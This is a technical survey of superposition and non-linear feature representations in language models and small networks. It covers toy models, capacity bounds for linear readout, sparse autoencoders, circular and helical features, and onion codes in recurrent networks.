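To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks whose features they knew in advance. Each input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

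$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network reads the feature along the same direction. Training minimises

$$\sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how costly an error on feature $i$ is.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

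Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions produces errors that outweigh the benefit of storing an extra feature. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative readings to zero. As features become sparser, more of the inputs with any active feature have only one. With five features, about 20% of these inputs have two or more active features at 90% sparsity, compared with 2% at 99% sparsity.

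In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their toy model. Correlations between features also changed the arrangement. Features that tended to occur together took orthogonal directions where possible, while features that never occurred together took opposite ones. When there were too few dimensions, the network sometimes merged two correlated features into one direction and lost the difference between them.

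Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks stored only some of the features, though still more than they had dimensions, while wide networks stored them all. The width needed to store them all grows roughly as $E\ln(m/E)$, where $m$ is the total number of features and $E$ is the average number active. Here that is $50\ln 200 \approx 265$, times a constant that depends on how much the features vary in strength.

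### Three features at 120 degrees

The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. Let the three directions be

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

with no bias. The dot product of any two is −½, so the linear reading of a feature is its strength minus half the combined strength of the other two.

| Feature strengths | Stored vector $h$ | Linear readings | After the ReLU |
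|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the output is exact. When two are active, the output for the absent feature is still correct, but the ReLU can't remove the interference between the active ones. Two equally strong features each come out at half strength, and a weak feature active alongside a strong one comes out as zero.

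A better decoder recovers every input with at most two active features. It subtracts the lowest of the linear readings from all three and multiplies the results by 2/3. The readings (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) become (1.5, 0.6, 0) and then (1, 0.4, 0). This works because an absent feature always has the lowest reading. Finding the lowest reading is a nonlinear step, so no weighted sum could replace this decoder.

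No method can recover the features in the last row from their vector, because three equal features produce the same vector as no features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate such collisions with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink of (1, 2/3, 2/3) are both stored as (1/3, 0).

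A linear readout can recover features poorly even when they almost never occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability $p$, that share a single dimension, with $h = x_1 - x_2$. Reading them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ fails only when both are present, and for $p = 0.01$ it gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 0.5 however rare the features are, because each feature supplies half the variance of $h$. A low $R^2$ from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. A probe that classifies does much better here, since the rule "$h$ is above ½" is wrong about the first feature on only one input in 10,000.

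### Does superposition break linearity?

Superposition leaves additive composition intact. In the toy model, $h$ is exactly $\sum_i x_i w_i$ however many features there are, and doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution. But linear decodability becomes approximate. For directions of length 1, the reading of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\ne i} x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

and the sum on the right is the interference. Other readout weights can reduce it but can't remove it for all features at once if they vary independently. Reading everything perfectly would require the combined effect of storing and reading to be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$, while anything that passes through $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$.

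Whether the remaining error matters depends mostly on sparsity. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 along random directions, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$ in size. For 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.11, small enough to tell active features from inactive ones most of the time. For a million active features, it would be about 16, and the readings would be useless.

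### How many features fit

How much does it cost to insist on linear reading? In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) answer this for a network that stores $m$ features as directions in $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ active at a time and strengths between −1 and 1. They require fixed linear readouts that recover every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of active features. At a fixed error, the number of dimensions they need satisfies

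$$c_1\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\le\; d \;\le\; c_2\,k^2\log m$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound holds when $m$ is large enough compared with $k$. If nonlinear decoding is allowed, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a classic result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

The upper bound has a short proof. In the worst case, the interference from all $k$ active features has the same sign and adds up to as much as $k$ times the largest overlap. Keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total below $\varepsilon$, and random directions can achieve this once $d$ exceeds $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$. The lower bound is harder to prove, and shows that no choice of directions and readouts works with a much smaller $d$.

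In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) argues that the $k^2$ comes from requiring linear reading to work for every combination of features. For one combination fixed in advance, interference along random directions has mixed signs and partly cancels, so it grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Linear reading then succeeds with high probability once $d$ reaches about $(2k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2m/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

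The table gives these dimensions for a million features and an error below ½, which is small enough to tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present. The middle column allows a 1% chance of failure. The last column leaves out a constant factor, so only its growth can be compared with that of the others.

| Active features $k$ | Linear, every combination | Linear, one given combination | Nonlinear, every combination (× a constant) |
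|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 760 | 60 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 | 120 |
| 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 | 220 |
| 50 | 550,000 | 7,600 | 500 |

By these formulas, a stream of 4,096 dimensions could hold a million features. Linear reading would be guaranteed to work for any 4 of them at once, and would very probably work for a given set of 26. The total number of features matters little because it enters the formulas only through a logarithm. Going from a million features to a billion raises the requirement in the first column by 50%.

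Adding a ReLU and a bias to each readout does not avoid the $k^2$. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)$ is positive exactly when a feature is present, then comparing $w\cdot h$ with a threshold also detects the feature, and Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for thresholds. The two features sharing one dimension are consistent with this bound because their ReLU readout fails when both are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for readouts like the toy model's. With well-chosen directions, these readouts can identify up to about $\sqrt d$ active features in the worst case, and about $d/\log m$ when the active features are random.

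Under the theorem, each feature's direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the *readouts* of the other features, but not necessarily to their directions. For example, $a_1 = (1, 0, 3)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1, 3)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9, yet the readouts $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ recover both features exactly. Angles between feature directions alone, which much of the work on the geometry of concepts measures, therefore don't determine how much the features interfere.

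None of this shows how many features a trained model stores. The theorem assumes that activations are sums of feature directions and describes what the best possible arrangement could do. Training may not find that arrangement, and nobody knows $m$ or $k$ for a real model. A model also doesn't have to read every feature accurately on combinations that never occur in text. Vompa's more generous figures assume random directions, whereas trained networks may place related features such as "Christmas" and "December" close together. The theorem does show that storing features linearly doesn't guarantee that they can be read linearly.

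### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes more resources than storing them. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can store exponentially many features in its dimensions, but a next layer with 10,000 neurons starts with only 10,000 linear readouts.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. Features can share neurons. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 only if both $a$ and $b$ are present. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c + e - 1)$ covers all six pairs of its four inputs. If at most two of these four features are ever present together, it outputs 1 when any pair is present, and other neurons that group the features differently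 can narrow down which pair it is.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer MLP that takes $m$ sparse features and approximately computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The MLP needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are already in superposition. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and $m^{2/3}$ is 100.

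The number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute is more limited for many tasks. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features.

Interference also builds up over many layers unless something removes it. Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers, which let a network of width $d$ imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. Adler and Shavit get close to $d^2$. For a width of 1,000, $d^{1.5}$ is about 32,000 and $d^2$ is 1,000,000. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to Hänni and colleagues keeping features approximately linearly readable between stages, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold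 after each stage. Nonlinear clean-up can therefore benefit a network, and the activation plateaus in language models may be a sign of it. But both constructions were designed by hand and do not show that trained models work this way.

### Interference between weights

Superposition also blurs the connections between features. Suppose $u_j$ is the direction of a feature in one layer, $r_i$ is the readout of a feature in a later layer, and $M$ is the matrix between them. The effective weight from the first feature to the second is $r_i \cdot M u_j$. It can be nonzero just because the directions overlap, even if the connection serves no purpose. In the 120-degree example, the weights between stored and recovered features are

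$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The task only requires the diagonal entries. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the other six entries "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

For this informal note, which they describe as very preliminary, Anthropic researchers trained toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They separated useful weights from interference by measuring how removing each weight changed the loss. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights were unrelated. Anthropic researchers had seen similar patterns in a one-layer language model in 2023. In that model, the useful and accidental weights of a feature that responds to base64-encoded text overlapped in size,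 so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

Testing every effective weight between features by removing it is impractical for a large model, because ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general rather than on one prompt. They designed attribution graphs largely to avoid it. Additive writing makes these weights easy to calculate, but it doesn't show which ones matter.

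### Evidence from language models

In toy models, researchers know the true features and can compare the learned directions with them. They don't know the true features for language models, so the evidence for superposition there is less direct.

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can do this even when features don't overlap. For example, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and we rotate both features by 45 degrees in that plane, each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are still orthogonal. So demonstrating superposition requires finding more readable features than dimensions.

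Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to provide this, since researchers have used them to extract millions of directions from language models. An SAE first estimates how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$, then adds up the corresponding directions:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_k c_k v_k$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the $c_k$ at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest few. The second equation builds additive composition of features into the SAE. Fitting an SAE therefore can't disprove additive composition, though a large reconstruction error would be evidence against it.

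The number of directions an SAE finds is also poor evidence for the number of features in the model, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and an SAE can split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues report that when Korznikov and others (2026) kept an SAE's directions close to their random starting values, it still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common tests. Such tests can't establish that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

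### Reading features one at a time

An SAE's encoder is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so the $k^2$ bound applies to it. Vompa argues that a transformer could store features too densely for such an encoder to separate, but still read them by using several layers.

One remedy is matching pursuit, which reads the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution and reads again. For the strengths (1, 0.4, 0) in the triangle, the ReLU missed feature 2. Matching pursuit first assigns 0.8 to feature 1 and subtracts $0.8\,w_1$. Feature 2 then has a reading of 0.3 in the remainder, so it can be detected. Repeating this moves the estimates towards 1 and 0.4.

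Vompa compared encoders on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, using simple children's stories and allowing 32 active features per token. A standard SAE explained 99.89% of the variance, but replacing the real activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100, from 1.983. An SAE with matching pursuit explained 99.90% and raised the loss by only 0.041. As with the linear replacements for whole layers, a reconstruction can have a nearly perfect $R^2$ and still lose information that affects the model's predictions. Reading in several steps doesn't always help, since a different iterative method raised the loss by 0.132 after 16 rounds, more than the standard SAE did.

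### What SAEs leave out

Researchers call the part of a model that their features fail to explain "dark matter". Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Even with 1,024 features active at a time, the SAE left 13.6% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part also affects the output more than its size suggests. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size did, in line with an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee.

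Claflin proposes that the missing part encodes how features combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety, and a sum of separate feature directions can't express this difference. To test the idea, Claflin trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from the SAE's own features, using a weighted sum of the features and a nonlinear part built from products of pairs:

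$$x - \hat x \;\approx\; b' + \sum_k c_k u_k + g\big(\{c_k c_l\}\big)$$

With the SAE restricted to its 250 most active features, this method reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. The weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction and the products for 4.5%. Most of the error that the method could predict was therefore linear in the features.

This weakens the case for nonlinear encoding, but it doesn't fully vindicate the SAE either. If the SAE's decoder were the best linear map from its features to the activation, adding another weighted sum of the same features could not reduce its squared error. The large linear gain shows that the decoder was not optimal for these 250 features, perhaps because it was trained with 1,024 active. Claflin also suggests that a much larger SAE might learn some of the missing combinations as separate features. The error that neither part could predict,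 more than three quarters of the total, remains unexplained.

Training both parts together with the SAE reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. It also reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 51.9%. The linear part alone reduced the distortion by 50.9% and the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, so here too the nonlinear part added little.

Claflin's most direct evidence for nonlinear encoding is that changing one of the learned combination features affected formal and casual words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027). But Claflin chose this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to formality and emotion. And because the model's later layers are nonlinear, an interaction in the output doesn't show that the activation itself stored the two features nonlinearly.

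### SAEs and simple probes

An SAE needs no labels, which makes it useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to detect, a linear probe is the obvious baseline. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, the logit lens worked better for steering than either method.

A probe and a standard SAE encoder both read features with a single linear map, so both can fail when several overlapping features are active in an unfamiliar combination. Vompa suggests that this is why SAEs generalised poorly to new combinations of features in a 2026 study by Barin-Pacela and others. If that is right, a larger dictionary would not solve the problem, because the encoder would still misread the features' strengths even if every direction were correct.

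## Features that do not fit a single direction

A standard SAE gives each feature one direction and lets only its strength vary. The days of the week fit this scheme badly because they repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Placing the days in order along a line puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Some language models instead represent the days on a circle, which keeps all neighbouring days close together.

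### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found such circles by looking at groups of SAE directions. If a feature occupies a plane, an SAE could cover it with two directions, but both would usually have to be active at once, and training penalises active features. The SAE does better with many directions spread around the plane, so that one of them is usually close to the activation. Neighbouring directions then have high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the resulting points formed.

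Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Others did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, the method found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variance. The first direction measured how strongly the feature was present. That strength sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

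Having two coordinates does not make something a single two-dimensional feature, because the coordinates might be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
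- The points form two groups that do not overlap, and $b$ is constant in one of them. An example is dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed.

If neither split is possible, the feature is irreducible. The two coordinates of points on a circle depend on each other however we rotate the circle. If the radius is 1, for example, the second coordinate must be 1 or −1 when the first is 0, but must be 0 when the first is 1.

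Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so the researchers scored each group on how far it was from either split. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the scores differently put the months 105th, so the ranking helps find candidates but does not confirm them.

### Three days later

We can put Monday at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and each following day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round. "Three days later" is then a turn of 154.3 degrees.

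| Start | Position | Three days later | Position | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−1.90, 0.43) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−1.52, −1.22) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | Monday | (1, 0) | (1.90, 0.43) |

Each day needs a different change. Adding Monday's change to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), which is on the opposite side of the circle from the right answer. Averaging the changes doesn't help, because every day is the start once and the end once over the whole week, so the changes add up to zero. The difference-of-means method would therefore produce no steering vector.

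A single matrix does work for every day:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}-0.90 & -0.43\\ 0.43 & -0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a rotation, which is a linear map of the plane. So the circle rules out a fixed vector for "three days later" but not a fixed matrix. If the number of days also varies, however, the network has to combine two angles, and

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

contains products of the coordinates. No linear map of the two inputs can compute it.

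Monday is the only day whose first coordinate is above 0.8, so a threshold on a single direction identifies it, and every other day can be identified the same way along its own direction. A researcher who trained a yes-or-no linear probe for each day would therefore get seven accurate probes, but they would not reveal that the days form a circle.

### Do the models use the circles?

To find out, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

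| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does little better than guessing, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to do this arithmetic with it.

In the other two models, the researchers trained a linear map from the activation at the day or month to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to the position of another day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day or month. Moving the point usually worked better than transferring the five directions of greatest variance.

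At layer 8 of Mistral, the edit left the new answer's logit 2.58 above the old one's on average. Using the plane from the SAE search instead gave a margin of 2.01. At layer 6, that plane still worked, with a margin of 2.32, but the circle fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect. The SAE plane was therefore more stable across layers than the supervised circle.

They also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, as they would if the circle represented continuous time. Because the edits erased everything outside the plane, they show that the circle is enough to determine the day, but not that the model normally uses only the circle.

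### A helix for addition

Numbers have both a size and repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as a fixed matrix times nine values: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

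With one value of $T$, this is an ordinary helix, a circle stretched along a line. The circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit, so 27 and 37 share a point on it but have different positions along the line.

To test causality, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, then inserted the fitted activation for the original number. The table shows how much the correct answer's logit rose in GPT-J at the best layer, for addition and five other tasks. The middle column shows the rise when they inserted only the nine directions of greatest variance.

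| Task | Whole activation | Nine top directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Whether $a$ is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, while a polynomial fit reached only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the original helix's success does not come merely from its nine adjustable directions. Removing the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the top directions, so numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses.

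Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the helix for $a + b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the one for $\cos(a+b)$, but could not isolate that step.

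A model could add numbers along a straight line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that using circles makes the answer more precise. On a line from 0 to 99, neighbouring numbers are about 1% of the line's length apart, so a little noise is enough to turn one into the other. On the circle for the last digit, they are 36 degrees apart.

### Counting characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985. That result alone would suggest that the model represents the character count along a single direction.

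The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variance between them. A linear probe still gets a high $R^2$ because the curve, like a helix, advances steadily along one direction as the count increases. The $R^2$ does not measure how the curve moves in the other five.

Two interventions support the six-dimensional description. Removing the subspace at an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the second, the last line of the prompt had 42 characters so far, and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count within those six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

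The extra dimensions let an attention head compare the character count with the line width. If each number were represented along a single direction, the head's score would be proportional to their product, so it would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. Because the numbers are represented along curves, the query and key matrices can rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, and the score peaks just before the line is full. One such head's matrices raised the maximum cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and widths from about 0.25 in the residual stream to almost 1. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

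Later in the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to the average activations separated line breaks from other tokens in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Haiku therefore uses curved features to produce a linearly decodable decision.

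The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the subspace. In another experiment, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to character counts, with an $R^2$ of just 0.18 over counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's directions had little effect within the main range of line widths but increased the errors on wider lines. Fine-tuning the model to place its counts on the helix gave an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced line and 4.6 for training on the task itself. The helix was a somewhat better target than a line, but it does not fully capture what the task requires.

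### A theory of curved features

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a general account of such features. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as dates around a year. If each value has its own direction, and the direction changes continuously with the value, the directions form a manifold (a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions) of the same basic kind as the feature. For example, dates form a closed loop, and years form a curve with two ends.

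Their main theorem adds an assumption about nearby values: the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. For two vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

since $g(0) = 1$. A short step along the curve therefore has a length proportional to $d$. Adding up short steps shows that distances along the whole curve are proportional to distances in the feature, even where the straight-line distance between two activations is misleading.

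In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century lay along a curve in almost perfect order but with uneven spacing. Modell and colleagues got a good fit (correlation 0.99) after measuring years by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. A model trained on recent text plausibly distinguishes recent years more finely. But the researchers chose this scale after a simpler one had failed, and a flexible choice of distance makes the theory easier to confirm. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. All these tests are correlational, with no interventions.

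They also explain why a network might bend a feature that could lie on a line. From a value $z$ stored on a line, a linear readout can only compute multiples of $z$ plus a constant. If the network stores $z$ and $z^2$, a linear readout can also compute

$$1 - (z - c)^2 = 1 - c^2 + 2cz - z^2$$

which is highest when $z = c$. A later layer can then detect "about 40 characters" with one weighted sum. Curvature in the stored feature thus makes more of its functions linearly decodable.

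Researchers have started to build tools for features that form shapes such as circles. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) addresses how to find these shapes when they share space with other features, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers activations along them. For the days of the week, that would mean moving the activation around the circle instead of along a fixed vector.

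### Storing position by magnitude

A more serious departure from linearity occurs in small recurrent networks. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. A GRU updates one state vector as it reads, so that vector must hold the whole sequence by the end.

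The smallest networks used nearly the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and marked its position by the size of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads the largest vector first, removes it, and then reads the next. Suppose token A is $(1, 0)$, token B is $(0, 1)$, the first position has scale 1 and the second has scale 0.1. Adding the scaled vectors gives $(1, 0.1)$ for the sequence AB and $(0.1, 1)$ for BA.

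| Sequence | State | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The coordinates always add up to 1.1, so all the information is in their difference. The sign of the difference gives the first token. But the second token alternates between A and B down the table, so no threshold on the difference can identify it. Reading it requires working out the first token and subtracting its contribution.

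The researchers tested this explanation by editing the state to replace one token with another. In one method, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. In a second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and in a third, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

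| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks had no usable linear subspaces, while the largest had one for each position. The scaled edits worked in the large networks too, so their success alone does not show that a network relies on magnitude. The evidence for the onion code is the failure of the linear edits in small networks, together with gates that close gradually over the sequence.

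These are small GRUs trained on an artificial task, not transformers. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could appear in transformers, where many features share limited space, but they did not test this. The GRU result is the only example of an onion code in Lee and colleagues' survey. The searches that found the circles and helices would probably miss an onion code, because they look for shapes within a feature's own subspace.

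Magnitude codes may be less common in transformers because attention can go back to the original tokens, so a transformer doesn't have to pack a sequence into one vector. Normalisation doesn't rule them out, since it removes the overall length of the residual stream but preserves the ratio between a large contribution and a small one.

### Which claims each case breaks

| Representation | Models | What fails | What still holds |
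|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (days, months) | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | One direction per feature; a fixed vector for "three days later" | The activation as a sum of features, with a plane for this one |
| Helix (numbers) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | One direction per feature; a fixed vector for "add 3" | The same, with nine dimensions |
| Twisting curve (character counts) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One direction per feature | The same, with about six dimensions |
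| Onion code (token positions) | Small GRUs | A separate subspace per position; linear decodability; strength as scaling | The state as a sum of vectors; edits that add a suitable vector |

For the first three cases, we can keep additive composition by replacing each feature's direction with a small matrix $V_k$ and its strength with a short list of numbers $f_k$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k V_k f_k$$

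Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which nearly orthogonal subspaces replace nearly orthogonal directions. They explain in a footnote that their features are "linear" because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension. This agrees with Olah's view that the number of dimensions is separate from linearity. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead present their helix as evidence against the strongest form of the LRH, and Lee and colleagues count both circles and helices as counterexamples to it.

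The two readings differ only in how they define the hypothesis. A circular feature refutes the claim that each feature has a single direction, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that activations are sums of contributions from separate subspaces. The weaker claim needs a limit on the dimension of those subspaces, because every feature lies in the full $d$-dimensional space. The average activations for the seven days of the week always lie in at most six dimensions after centring, so finding them in two is informative. Finding the averages for 150 character counts mostly in six dimensions is also informative.

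The onion code does not fit either version. Its state is still a sum, but doubling a token's vector changes where the token appears to be in the sequence, not how strongly it is present. This violates the scaling half of Olah's definition.

### What happens without any linearity

If some features are not linear, researchers could allow any invertible map between activations and features. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a drawback of this approach in causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher transforms the network's activations and designates part of the result as one of the algorithm's variables. Swapping that part between two inputs should change the network's output just as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's output.

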